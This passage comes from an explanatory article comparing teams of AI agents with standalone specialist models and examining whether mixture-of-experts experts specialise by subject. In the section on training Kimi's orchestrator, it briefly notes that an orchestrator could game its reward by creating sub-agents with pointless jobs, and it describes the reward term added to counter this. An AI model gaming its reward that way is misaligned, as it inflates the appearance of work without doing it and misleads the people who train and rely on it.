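The similarity may extend to teams without a coordinator. Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, studied agents that each answer a question, discuss it and then answer again. They used a formula that sociologists developed for the way opinions spread in groups. Agent i's belief after round t is a list of probabilities for the possible answers, written b_i(t), and its initial belief is s_i. After each round the belief becomes

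$$b_i(t+1) = \gamma_i s_i + (1-\gamma_i)\,\alpha_i\, b_i(t) + (1-\gamma_i)(1-\alpha_i)\sum_j w_{ij}\, b_j(t)$$

Here γ is the agent's stubbornness, the weight it keeps on its first answer. The number α determines how much of the remaining weight it puts on its current belief, and w_ij is the share of its attention to others that goes to agent j. If the agents repeat this until their beliefs stop changing, the team's answer is a weighted average of the initial beliefs:

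$$b^* = \sum_j \pi_j s_j$$

The weight π_j is agent j's influence on the result. If the weights were the same for every question, the team would be an ordinary average of its members. Bause and colleagues found that the parameters change with the question when agents running GPT-5.4 Mini discuss multiple-choice problems. The discussion therefore acts like a router, giving different agents more weight on different questions.

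They also proved when such a team does better than its best single member. The condition is

$$\text{specialisation gain} + \text{diversity} > \text{routing regret}$$

The specialisation gain is how much the error would fall if the best agent for each question answered it, instead of the agent that is best on average. Diversity is the benefit of averaging beliefs that differ. Routing regret is the extra error from giving influence to agents that are worse on the question at hand.

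Suppose a team has a legal agent and a medical agent, and half of its questions are legal and half medical. Each question has two possible answers, and each agent gives the right one a probability of 0.9 in its own field and 0.5 in the other. Bause and colleagues measure error as the sum, over both answers, of the squared gap between the stated probability and the truth. This error is 0.02 in an agent's own field and 0.50 outside it, so either agent alone averages 0.26. With perfect routing the error would be 0.02, so the specialisation gain is 0.24.

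| Influence of the agent that knows the field | Team's probability for the right answer | Diversity | Routing regret | Team's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.86 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 10% | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.43 | 0.42 |

The team does better than either agent alone if the agent that knows the field has more than about 35% of the influence. Below that, discussion makes the answer worse, even though one member knew the right one.

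More competent agents therefore need more influence, but agents can't observe each other's competence directly. In the experiments, an agent's influence depended mainly on how confident it was relative to the others, and teams tended to settle on the view of one or a few members. That works if agents are more confident when they are right, but a team of confidently wrong agents can do worse than a plain average of their answers. An MoE model has an advantage here because training adjusts its router whenever a poor choice of experts raises the loss, whereas nobody trained these agents to defer to the right agent.

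The result covers discussion of questions with a fixed list of answers, but most large teams in use split up work without debating it. Bause and colleagues also point out that the result doesn't rule out a stronger single model, such as one trained to reproduce the team's answers.

### Directing a team with prompts

Anthropic's research system relies on prompts to make the orchestrator delegate well. Early versions sometimes created fifty sub-agents for a simple question, so its engineers added rules to the prompts for how much effort to spend on each kind of question. Finding a simple fact takes one agent and three to ten tool calls, a direct comparison takes two to four sub-agents with ten to fifteen calls each, and complex research takes more than ten sub-agents. The engineers also changed the system to run three to five sub-agents at once, each using several tools in parallel, which cut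 research time by up to 90% on complex questions.

On an internal test of research questions, Claude Opus 4 directing a team of Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone. One task was to name the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The team divided the companies among its sub-agents and found the answers, while the single agent ran its searches one after another and failed.

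The 90.2% is a relative gain, and the team used many more tokens. In Anthropic's analysis of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in scores, which suggests that the extra tokens account for much of the team's advantage. A team would still be useful in that case, because a single agent can't make good use of so many tokens once its context window is full. But a better model can help more than extra tokens. Anthropic gained more by upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 than by doubling the older model's token budget.

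Prompts can't always produce a good division of work. *SwarmBench* (2026) tests how well models direct sub-agents when given only instructions. Kimi K2.5 kept the most sub-agents running at once, but it saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Running more agents at once doesn't help if they repeat each other's work or wait for each other.

### Training a model to delegate

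A developer can instead use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes the behaviour that earned high rewards more likely. Moonshot trained K2.5, its January 2026 model, this way and calls the resulting system Agent Swarm. The May 2026 survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* found no other industrial system whose developers had publicly described training the orchestrator this way.

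*Kimi K2.5* (2026), the model's technical report, describes the method. Moonshot trained only the orchestrator and kept the sub-agents' parameters fixed. Training both at once would have made it impossible to assign credit for a good answer, since a team can succeed despite a poor sub-agent or fail despite several good ones. Moonshot also started with small sub-agents, which need less compute, and switched to larger ones later.

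The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

The last part, r_perf, scores the final answer. An orchestrator that starts out bad at delegating gets better answers by doing everything itself, so training on the final answer alone may never teach it to use a team. The first part therefore rewards it for creating sub-agents. The orchestrator can earn this reward by creating sub-agents with pointless jobs, so the second part rewards completed subtasks. Moonshot gradually reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so that by the end only the quality of the answer counted.

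Moonshot also changed how it counts steps. A limit on total steps would penalise delegation, so it limited "critical steps" instead. For each stage of the work, these are the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent:

$$\text{CriticalSteps} = \sum_{t} \left( S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)} \right)$$

Suppose an orchestrator uses one step to split a 60-step job among three sub-agents. The count is that step plus the steps in the longest sub-agent job, so an even split gives 21 and a split of 10, 10 and 40 gives 41, although the total work is the same. Adding ten more sub-agents with trivial jobs changes neither figure, so the orchestrator lowers the count only by splitting the work evenly enough to shorten the longest job.

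Moonshot trained the model on tasks that one agent could hardly finish within the limit, such as searching many independent sources or reading very long documents. It did not instruct the model to delegate, and left it to work out how to divide the tasks.

The results below come from the technical report and the K2.6 release notes. WideSearch tests how well a system collects many facts from many sources, and Moonshot built its in-house test from tasks that suit parallel work.

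| Test and model | Single agent | Agent Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, K2.5, full history kept | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| BrowseComp, K2.5, history cleared when the window fills | 74.9 | 78.4 |
| BrowseComp, K2.6, history cleared when the window fills | 83.2 | 86.3 |
| WideSearch, K2.5 | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| In-house test, K2.5 | 41.6 | 58.3 |

The technical report emphasizes the team's 17.8-point gain on BrowseComp, but the team leads a single agent that clears its history and continues by only 3.5 points with K2.5 and 3.1 with K2.6. The team's advantage on this test therefore comes largely from coping with a full context window, and clearing the history achieves most of the same gain with fewer resources. A newer model working alone can also outperform an older team, as when K2.6 scored 80.8 on WideSearch, above the 79.0 a K2.5 team scored three months earlier.

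The case for the swarm is stronger on speed. On WideSearch it reached a given score three to four and a half times faster than a single agent, and the advantage grew with the score required. Moonshot AI's release notes, *Kimi K2.5*, give limits of 100 sub-agents and 1,500 tool calls for a swarm. K2.6 raised the limits to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps. By Amdahl's law, a speed-up of 4.5 from twenty or more agents implies that about a fifth of the work ran in sequence, if the agents lost no time to other delays. Tripling the number of sub-agents would then do little to shorten one such task. It would help more with tasks that have more independent parts, such as Moonshot's example of using 300 sub-agents to find the leading creators in 100 YouTube categories. Moonshot AI's product page, *Agent Swarm*, says that swarm tasks use significantly more of a customer's credits than ordinary agent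 tasks.

### Eighty million tokens of documents

Legal due diligence, the review of a company's documents before someone buys it, suits a team because the material is far too long for one context window. Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, describes its own test in *Tenet Research Preview*. A single task involves up to 80 million tokens, enough to fill about 300 context windows the size of K2.6's. The agent has to find the risks in the documents and write a memo, which graders check against a list of criteria.

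The best system among frontier models and ready-made coding agents met 43.8% of the criteria. Harvey then built a harness in which the main agent keeps the documents in a programming environment, searches and splits them with code, and gives pieces to sub-agents to read. The main agent never loads the whole collection into its context window. With GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, as the main agent, the harness met 46.1%.

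Training made a bigger difference. Harvey trained GLM-5.2 further on the model's own runs that had covered the documents most thoroughly, and the score rose 14 points to 60.1%. The company attributes most of the gain to correcting the model's tendency to delegate too little of the reading. The base model and harness stayed the same, so the gain measures the effect of training. The 2.3-point gap between the best existing system and the untrained team is harder to interpret, because both the model and the harness may differ. Harvey designed the test and has a commercial interest in the result. Even the trained team missed about two in five criteria.

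### Ten thousand agents and one proof

The largest example comes from mathematics. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that a group of 10,000 agents had found a singularity in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*). The agents proved that the equations can produce infinite speeds in a finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. They worked largely on their own for 88 hours, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. That is 880,000 hours of agent work, or about a century of nonstop work for one agent. OpenAI executives quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) put the cost in the "millions of dollars", or between one and ten dollars per agent-hour.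 A mathematician claims that his work on a related proof with OpenAI's coding tool Codex influenced the direction of the company's effort, which OpenAI denies (Ferreira, 2026, *OpenAI solution for the Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy*).

The proof shows that a very large team of agents can produce a major result in days. The team's share of the credit is less clear, because the agents used an internal model that, according to Axios, OpenAI described as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", its flagship at the time.

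Mathematics suits large numbers of agents because a computer can check a finished proof, so a team needs only one successful attempt. If 10,000 agents each had an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of finding a proof, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 63%. Copies of one model tend to try similar ideas, so their attempts are not independent and the real benefit of numbers is smaller. An orchestrator can recover some of that benefit by assigning agents different approaches. A due-diligence memo is harder to produce this way, because no program can confirm that it covers every risk, so the team can't simply keep the one attempt that worked.

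## The case for standalone specialist models

Harvey's due-diligence team gained 14 points from further training of its main model. A standalone specialist model relies on that kind of training alone. Its developer picks one field and accepts that the model may be poor at everything else. Supporters expect better answers in that field, lower costs and a model that its owner controls.

### Ways to make a specialist

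Some specialists aren't language models. Stockfish, a chess engine, searches through possible moves and uses a small neural network to evaluate the resulting positions. It runs on an ordinary computer and plays far better than any human. AlphaFold 2 and the weather model GraphCast were also each designed around a single problem. This approach needs a problem that people can state precisely, along with either exact rules, as in chess, or a large stock of measured answers, as with protein structures. Such a system is hard to beat at the problem it was built for. In *Generalization or Memorization?* (Tang, 2026), Stockfish 18 found the right move every time on 300 checkmate puzzles, with a twentieth of a second per move.

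A developer can also train a language model from scratch on one field. Tang's KinGPT, which has 25 million parameters, was trained only on 13.4 million chess positions, each paired with the best move. Training repeated these positions until the model had processed 500 billion characters. By the 6ND rule, that takes 7.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, about one forty-thousandth of Kimi K2's training run. KinGPT solved 74.5% of the checkmate puzzles. ChessGPT, a language model with 3 billion parameters that other researchers had fine-tuned on chess text from the web, solved 16% on its first try. Performance depends heavily on the choice and amount of data, though. A version of KinGPT trained on only 55,000 positions, all from full games and none from puzzles, solved 2%.

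A specialist model can be cheap enough for a hobbyist to train. *When Smaller Models Win* (Rosenblat, 2026, reprinted by O'Reilly) describes training a 15-million-parameter chess model from scratch on a Mac mini. The model correctly predicted a human player's next move 27% of the time. Rosenblat expects to do much better with a bigger model and a tokeniser that splits each move into parts.

Continued pretraining takes a general model and keeps training it to predict the next word, now on text from one field. In *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (2026), Seto, Ablin and colleagues at Apple trained each of their 1.3-billion-parameter specialists on about 24 billion tokens from its field, several times the length of the English Wikipedia. At the training speed they report, that takes about 240 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. The specialists all started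 from the same general model, which took about 3,400 chip-hours to train.

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning need much less data, because the base model already has the language skills. In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026; not the Tang who developed KinGPT) started with an open-weight Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters that could solve almost no chess puzzles. Stockfish supplied the best line of play for each of about 40,000 puzzles, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote an explanation of each solution as if it were discovering the answer itself. Fine-tuning on these explanations raised the model's accuracy on a separate set of 900 puzzles to 40.9%, and reinforcement learning on about 40,000 more puzzles raised it to 48.1%.

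The order of the two steps was essential because a model that never solves a puzzle earns no reward to learn from. The whole process ran on four H100 chips. The finished model, C1, learned from about 1/170 as many positions as KinGPT and can explain its moves in words, which KinGPT can't. But KinGPT, which is 1/160 the size of C1, found the right first move more often on a similar set of puzzles.

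### The argument from limited capacity

The main argument for specialists is that resources are limited. Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that a system that directs its energy at a finite set of tasks will do better on them than one that spreads the same energy over an unlimited set. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, that no single learning algorithm is best for every problem. They also point to biology, where an organism that improves in one niche often gets worse in others, and to markets, where competition removes firms that fall below the standard their customers need.

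In *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence*, Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues (2026) state as a proposition that, at fixed capacity, a narrow model beats a broad one in the narrow model's field, by a margin that grows with the number of fields the broad model covers. The proposition assumes that the fields are largely independent, but real fields share language and reasoning skills. The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't settle whether narrow models are better either, because it averages over every conceivable problem, and the fields people work in have far more in common than those problems do.

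Leitão Filho and colleagues support their proposition with Mini-Enedina, a model of 37.5 million parameters that analyses how machine shafts bend and whether they will fail. They trained it from scratch on 60,000 problems (621 million tokens) that a conventional solver program had generated and checked. On 6,000 new problems from the same generator, every answer had the right structure and passed the numerical checks, although the model failed to stop correctly on 15% of the hardest ones. It produces repetitive nonsense when asked about history or literature, which its developers count as a safety feature because nobody would mistake the output for an answer.

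The experiment can't show that narrow training caused the success, because Leitão Filho and colleagues did not fine-tune a general model of similar size on the same 60,000 problems. They acknowledge that such a model might do as well. No engineer assessed the answers, and the test questions came from the same templates as the training data.

Seto and colleagues ran a cleaner test of the capacity argument with invented phone books. Each book held 80,000 random names and 22-digit numbers, and the model, with 12.9 million parameters, was too small to memorise two different books. They trained it on both books together, then trained a separate copy on each, varying how they split a fixed training budget between the two stages. When the books were identical, more joint training was always better. When the books shared half their entries or none, accuracy peaked with 20% to 40% of the budget in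 the joint stage, then fell towards zero as the joint share grew. Specialists therefore have a larger advantage when their fields overlap less. Some joint training helped even when the books had no entries in common, presumably because the model had to learn their shared format only once.

### Training one model, then sixteen

Seto and colleagues applied the same method to real text. They took a large collection of web pages, cut it into passages and used a small language model to place each passage near others of similar meaning. An algorithm then divided the passages into K = 16 clusters of equal size. They trained one general model on D tokens from the whole collection, copied it sixteen times and trained each copy on D′ tokens from a single cluster. The total number of training tokens is

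$$D_T = D + K D'$$

After training, a small router uses the opening of a new document to pick the copy whose cluster is nearest. Given 32 tokens, it picked the full document's cluster 88% of the time.

The developer has to decide when to stop training the general model and split it. Let L(D, D′) be the loss averaged over all sixteen fields. Suppose the general model has read D tokens and the developer can afford a small number δ more. Spending them on general training lowers the loss in every field, and the change is

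$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial D}\,\delta$$

If the developer splits the model instead, each copy receives only δ/K tokens, so the change is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial D'}\,\frac{\delta}{K}$$

Both changes are negative, because training lowers the loss. Splitting is better when its change is larger in size, which gives the condition

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial D'} > K\left(-\frac{\partial L}{\partial D}\right)$$

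A specialised token must cut its own field's loss more than K times as fast as a general token does, because a general token helps all K fields at once while a specialised token helps only one.

Suppose, using invented rates, that 16 billion tokens are left and each billion tokens of general training lowers the loss by 0.001 in every field, so continuing would lower it by 0.016. Splitting would give each of the sixteen copies one billion tokens. If that lowers the loss in each copy's field by 0.012, the developer should keep training the general model. If general training later slows to 0.0005 per billion tokens, the same 16 billion tokens would lower the loss by only 0.008. Splitting is then better if a billion specialised tokens still lower the loss by 0.012.

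The condition gives the earliest point at which splitting helps, but not the best one. Seto and colleagues found that a developer with a larger budget should continue general training past that point. As the budget grows, the best number of general tokens rises, but their share of the total falls.

To find the best split, they needed a formula for the loss in field k after D general tokens and D_k specialised ones:

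$$L = E_0 + E_\Delta + \frac{A}{D_k^{\alpha_1} + c\,D^{\alpha_2}} + \frac{B}{N^{\kappa}}$$

$$E_\Delta = \frac{E_p}{\left[1+(N/N_s)^{\gamma_1}\right]\left[1+(D_k/D_s)^{\gamma_2}\right]}$$

As in the law for MoE models, N is the number of parameters, the fraction with A is the loss from too little text, the fraction with B is the loss from too few parameters, and the other letters are fitted constants. Both kinds of token reduce the loss from too little text, but at different rates. E_Δ represents the capacity argument as the extra loss a model has because it must hold every field at once. Specialised training reduces this loss, but so does a larger N, so specialists have less of it to remove when the general model is bigger. Seto and colleagues built that behaviour into the formula, so the fit supports it but doesn't prove it. With constants fitted to models of up to 1.3 billion parameters,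 the formula predicted the loss of 2.7-billion-parameter models to within 0.012 on average.

### What the split models gained

The table compares general models with split families that used about the same training compute. Each score is an average over eight multiple-choice tests of school science, common sense, reading and a broad range of academic subjects. The token counts for the 2.7-billion-parameter models follow from the 6ND rule.

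| System | Parameters run per token | Parameters stored | General tokens | Tokens per specialist | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, 1.3 billion | 1.3 billion | 1.3 billion | 720 billion | none | 62.3 |
| Sixteen specialists | 1.3 billion | 20.8 billion | 340 billion | 24 billion | 64.3 |
| General, 2.7 billion | 2.7 billion | 2.7 billion | 350 billion | none | 64.2 |
| Sixteen specialists | 2.7 billion | 43.2 billion | 220 billion | 8 billion | 65.6 |
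| General, 6.7 billion | 6.7 billion | 6.7 billion | 140 billion | none | 65.1 |

Splitting added 2.1 points at the smaller size and 1.5 at the larger. The smaller specialists matched a general model that needs twice the computation per token, and the larger ones beat a 6.7-billion-parameter general model, two and a half times their size, by 0.6 points. That small lead comes almost entirely from one science test and one reading test, and the general model was ahead on four of the eight tests, including the broad academic one.

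The specialists did better than a general model on text from particular professions. Seto and colleagues measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between. The specialists' perplexity was on average 9.3% lower across five kinds of text than that of a general model with the same training compute. The improvement was 16% on court opinions and 4% on mathematics exercises, which fits the idea that specialists gain more where a field has its own vocabulary and facts than where it mostly requires a skill.

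They report that, at large budgets, a general model would need up to fifty times as much text to match the loss of a split family. The multiplier is so large because a small model gains almost nothing from more text late in training. Matching even a slight improvement then takes an enormous number of tokens. No run in the study exceeded 720 billion tokens, so the fifty-fold figure presumably comes from the fitted curves. A developer with fifty times the compute would also build a bigger model instead of training a small one on fifty times the text.

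The sixteen 2.7-billion specialists together store more than six times as many parameters as the 6.7-billion general model. The natural comparison would have been a similarly sized MoE model, with 43 billion total and 2.7 billion active parameters, but Seto and colleagues didn't train one. They did apply splitting to a small MoE model with 3.8 billion total and 0.7 billion active parameters, and average perplexity fell by 2.2%. One of the sixteen clusters accounted for about two-fifths of the gain. Splitting can therefore improve an MoE model, but the split version stored sixteen times as many parameters as the original. Their results don't show whether separate specialists or a single large pool of experts makes better use of the same memory.

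### How much general training a specialist needs

Each 1.3-billion-parameter specialist trained on 340 billion general tokens and 24 billion from its own field, so general text made up 93% of its training. For the 2.7-billion-parameter specialists, it was over 96%. Larger models had to train longer on general text before splitting them into specialists became worthwhile. For a company that wants one specialist, most of the training is therefore general, and the company can usually skip that stage only by adopting someone else's base model.

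Specialists with 1.3 billion parameters that were trained on one cluster from the start did far worse than a general model at budgets of 120, 240 and 360 billion tokens. They needed about 40 billion tokens of shared training first to match it. Only a much smaller model, with 125 million parameters and 200 billion tokens of training, did better when Seto and colleagues split it into specialists from the start. It had so little capacity that it had already learned most of what it could hold. KinGPT and Mini-Enedina are smaller still, which may explain why training them on one field alone worked.

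The gains also shrink when only part of the family is available. Seto and colleagues tried using only the two specialists that best matched the broad academic test. With 10 billion tokens of shared training, this pair scored 53.9 on the eight tests, against 56.9 for all sixteen specialists. With 120 billion tokens, the gap narrowed, with scores of 59.6 and 61.5. A set of seven specialists, chosen to cover all the tests, came within 0.6 points of the full sixteen. A hospital that buys one specialist pays less, but it should expect worse answers to questions from neighbouring fields.

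### Private data and tacit judgement

For private data, Seto and colleagues suggest keeping the sensitive text out of the shared training stage and using it only to train a separate copy of the model, so nobody else's model is trained on it.

That arrangement may waste some of the data's value. *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, a paper from March 2026, describes mixing a small set of specialised text into pretraining instead and repeating it ten to fifty times. It reports that in tests on chemistry, music and mathematical proofs, the resulting models did better in the field and forgot less general knowledge than models given the same text only in fine-tuning. But an owner of private data can do this only by running the pretraining or by handing the data to a company that does. Most hospitals and law firms will accept the loss and adapt a finished model.

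Experts also know things they can't write down. Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* describes how the AI laboratory of the investment firm Bridgewater tried to automate small decisions its investors make every day, such as whether a news article matters to them or where the boilerplate in a report begins. With a one-line description of each task, versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT were right about half the time. Detailed instructions from the investors raised their accuracy to the mid-70s, and the best model reached 78.2%. Improving the prompts automatically didn't raise accuracy any more.

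Bridgewater then trained an open-weight Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters on human-labelled examples. Non-experts wrote the first labels and made many mistakes. To find them, Bridgewater trained a model on those labels and sent its investors only the cases where the model's answer still differed from the label it was trained on. The final model's accuracy rose from 44.8% to 84.7%. It made about 30% fewer errors than the best frontier model in the comparison and cost 13.8 times less per task.

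The frontier models in this comparison received instructions, while the Qwen3 model learned from labelled examples. The result is therefore stronger evidence for training on labels than for using a smaller or separate model. A frontier model trained on the same labels might have done better. Few customers can test this because, according to O'Reilly, many frontier model companies have withdrawn their fine-tuning services. Thinking Machines sells the training service that Bridgewater used, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

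Some kinds of judgement leave too few examples to learn from. *CHSM8* (2026) describes a chess model that follows prompts about playing style. Its developers also fine-tuned a separate model for each of fourteen players, but these mostly failed because each would need far more games than the player has put online. On 1,398 new games, a single model prompted with a player's name picked the player's exact move 54.6% of the time, compared with 55.5% for the dedicated models. The prompted model scored slightly better on the probability it gave to the real moves. One person's style may therefore be easier to capture with a broader model of the field, whereas a firm can collect labels from all its investors.

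### Cost, speed and control

Small specialists are cheap to run partly because they run fewer parameters and partly because they write fewer tokens, which also shortens the wait for an answer. C1 used an average of 178 tokens per chess puzzle, while GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of 2025, used about 12,200. But GPT-5 solved 76.7% of the puzzles and C1 solved 48.1%, so the saving makes sense only where a wrong answer does little harm or someone can catch it. A chess learner who wants quick hints may prefer C1, but a company that has to act on each answer probably won't.

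Rosenblat gives several examples of small models that also win on quality. LiteResearcher, with 4 billion parameters, beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 on some tests of searching for information. Docling, whose smallest model has 258 million parameters, converts PDF files to text, a task that rarely needs a general-purpose model.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, reduces the cost of training and hosting. It leaves the base model's parameters unchanged and adds a small correction to each large matrix W:

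$$W' = W + BA$$

If W is a 2,560 by 2,560 matrix, it contains about 6.6 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B is 2,560 by 16 and A is 16 by 2,560, so training adjusts only 81,920 numbers, or 1.25% as many. A hosting company can keep one base model in memory for all its customers and load each customer's correction when a request arrives. The hospital with a few hundred questions a day no longer has to pay for idle memory, and it can move its correction to another host that serves the same base model.

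LoRA's correction has less room to store new knowledge than the full set of parameters. Tang and colleagues compared methods for the fine-tuning stage of C1. LoRA reached 32.1% at rank 16 and 38.8% at rank 64, while training every parameter reached 40.9%. They attribute the difference to chess being almost new to the model. A firm that wants to adjust the tone or format of a model's answers would probably lose less by using LoRA.

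People who run their own models can also control the output directly. Rosenblat again uses chess as an example. A program can block every illegal move before the model makes it, if the program's author has access to the code that runs the model. Companies that offer models only through a chat interface seldom allow this.

Tang tested a related alternative to specialised training, using RedPajama, a general model with 3 billion parameters. The chess program Stockfish rejected illegal or weak moves and prompted the model to try again, up to ten times. RedPajama's rate of legal moves rose from 19.3% to 95.3%, and its rate of best moves from 1.2% to 21.2%, close to what ChessGPT, which was trained on chess text, achieved in a single try. Stockfish can find the best move itself, so the method is more useful in fields where checking an answer is much easier than finding one.

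Rosenblat accepts that general models are more convenient and good enough for most tasks. Raffi Krikorian of Mozilla, who reviewed the article, adds that they suit a young company that hasn't yet worked out what it needs. The cost of training a specialist is easier to recover once the task is clear and repeats thousands of times a day.

### Competition and accumulated learning

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now leads the start-up Safe Superintelligence, expects competition to produce specialists even if general learning systems succeed. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described a future in which AI learns on the job, as a new employee does. Companies would then settle into different niches, and one might be especially good at litigation, for example. "Competition loves specialization," he said, comparing the process to evolution.

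Patel objected that a system able to learn any job could learn all of them. A single company could put a copy to work in every occupation and combine what the copies learned, which human workers can't do. Sutskever replied that learning takes investment, so once a company has spent a great deal of compute and experience on becoming excellent at one activity, rivals may not think it worthwhile to catch up. Patel pointed out that the first company to build such a learner would still have the resources to cover every job. Sutskever called the argument valid but said he had a strong intuition that events would go another way.

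The disagreement is about systems that don't exist yet, and the answer depends on how much it costs to copy skill. People specialise partly because each has only one working life, while software can run as many copies at once. If those copies can also pool their learning cheaply, Patel's objection is the stronger argument. If learning a field in depth stays expensive, or depends on customers and data that one company holds, rival companies have good reason to choose different fields.

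Sutskever also thinks pretrained models are so alike because they learn from the same data, and that differences begin to appear in the reinforcement learning that follows. C1 and Bridgewater's model fit this pattern. Both started from Qwen3 models that anyone can download, and their developers set C1 apart with chess solutions and Bridgewater's model with investors' labels.

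## Do the experts inside a model specialise by subject?

C1 and Bridgewater's model became specialists through further training, but a mixture-of-experts model might already contain specialists. If each expert handled one subject, a hospital could keep Kimi K3's medical experts, delete the rest and avoid most of the cost of the memory the full model needs. K3 would then be a set of specialists, and choosing between a general model and a specialist would matter much less.

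Researchers have put forward four accounts of what an expert does:

- It follows tokens and grammar. One expert handles prepositions and another handles punctuation, whatever the text is about.
- It follows a subject, such as medicine or law.
- It performs a narrow operation, such as closing the brackets in a formula.
- It covers a scattered bundle of small topics, such as medical conditions and electronic components.

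A medical model would be easy to extract from a mixture-of-experts model only if the experts specialised by subject. If they specialised in features such as prepositions or formulas, medical text would use experts throughout the network, because it contains those features too.

### Routing by token and by context

In 2024, Mixtral's developers looked for subject specialists among its experts using the Pile, a public collection that sorts text by source, such as research papers, computer code and medical abstracts. According to *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026), they found that the share of tokens each expert received hardly varied between sources, and that routing seemed to follow syntax more closely than topic.

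Mixtral may be unusual. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) suspect that its experts began as copies of one dense network, which would have left them similar to one another. OpenMoE, another model of that period, sent a token to the same experts regardless of context, which Wang and colleagues attribute to too little training.

Their own account starts from the router matrix W. The scores of two tokens can't differ by more than the difference between their vectors allows:

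$$\|Wx_1 - Wx_2\| \le \|W\|\,\|x_1 - x_2\|$$

Tokens with similar vectors therefore go to similar experts, although tokens with very different vectors can end up at the same experts too. Subject affects routing only through its effect on the vector. In the first layer, the vector depends mostly on the word itself, and attention then adds context layer by layer. In OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, the word "apple" went to largely the same experts in the first layer whether it appeared in an everyday sentence or a passage of code, but the overlap shrank in later layers. So experts in the same model can specialise by token in early layers and by subject in later ones.

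Expert use also depends on whether the model is reading or writing. In deep layers, the model sometimes used nearly identical experts to read prompts on unrelated subjects, but its choice of experts diverged once it began to write. A study that records expert use only during reading would miss this difference.

### Narrow operations or scattered bundles

In *The Expert Strikes Back* (April 2026), Herbst, Wermter and Lee labelled several hundred experts in three models (OLMoE, ERNIE-4.5-21B and Qwen3-30B). For each expert, they collected the twenty passages where its output changed a token's vector most, and a language model summarised them in a one-sentence label. A second language model used that label to separate ten passages that activated the expert from ten that didn't. Most labels scored above 0.8 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is lowered by both missed passages and false alarms.

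The labels mostly describe narrow tasks. One OLMoE expert completes chemical word endings such as "-amine", and another closes brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX. A Qwen3 expert responds to the provinces and counties of Iran. A few experts come close to being subject specialists, such as one in OLMoE that works mainly on patents and legal documents.

To check the pattern without labels, Herbst and colleagues sorted the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters of related tokens, then measured how much the tokens each expert promotes differ from its layer's average. In late layers, the difference was much larger with 5,000 clusters than with 10. They took this as evidence that experts specialise in narrow tasks rather than broad subjects. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because such a measure tends to rise as the clusters get finer, whatever the expert does.

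RouterInterp, from October 2026, supports the account of scattered bundles. Lasy and colleagues studied gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's internal vectors into many thousands of features, each with a meaning a person can usually name. For each expert, they took the twenty features that best predicted when the router would choose it, and sorted the features' descriptions into about fifty groups by meaning. A subject specialist's features would all fall into one group, while twenty random features would land in about 16.6. The average was 11.3 groups for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE, so experts have some theme but not a single subject. One expert, for example, responded to both C++ preprocessor commands and herbs and spices.

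Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons for such odd pairings. Topics that rarely appear together can share an expert without competing for its capacity. Load balancing may also spread related tokens across different experts.

They also repeated the Mixtral test on gpt-oss-20b, using about 10 million tokens from sixteen parts of the Pile. For each expert and source, they divided the source's share of the expert's tokens by the source's share of all tokens. These ratios clustered closely around one in early, middle and late layers, although a few experts favoured GitHub code or research papers. If the experts specialised by subject, most ratios would be near zero and a few would be far above one.

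The two papers disagree about how well one sentence can describe an expert. When Lasy and colleagues tried Herbst's labelling method, its F1 score was 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE. Their test was harder because it drew on any passage the expert processed, not just those where it had the strongest effect, and only 15% of the passages were positive. Answering "yes" every time would score 0.26 on that test but 0.67 on the one Herbst and colleagues used, which makes their score of 0.8 less impressive. A single label seems to describe what an expert does at its most active and to miss much of its ordinary work. Lasy's own explanations, which list several topics for each expert, scored 0.49 and 0.60, so they are incomplete too.

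### How training changes specialisation

In *MoE Routing Testbed*, Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues at Amazon (2026) set up a test where the right specialisation was known in advance. They trained small models on Wikipedia articles in eight languages with different scripts, including Thai, Hebrew and Korean. Each model had 32 experts and used four per token, so each language could have its own four. A reference router could force tokens to the experts reserved for their language.

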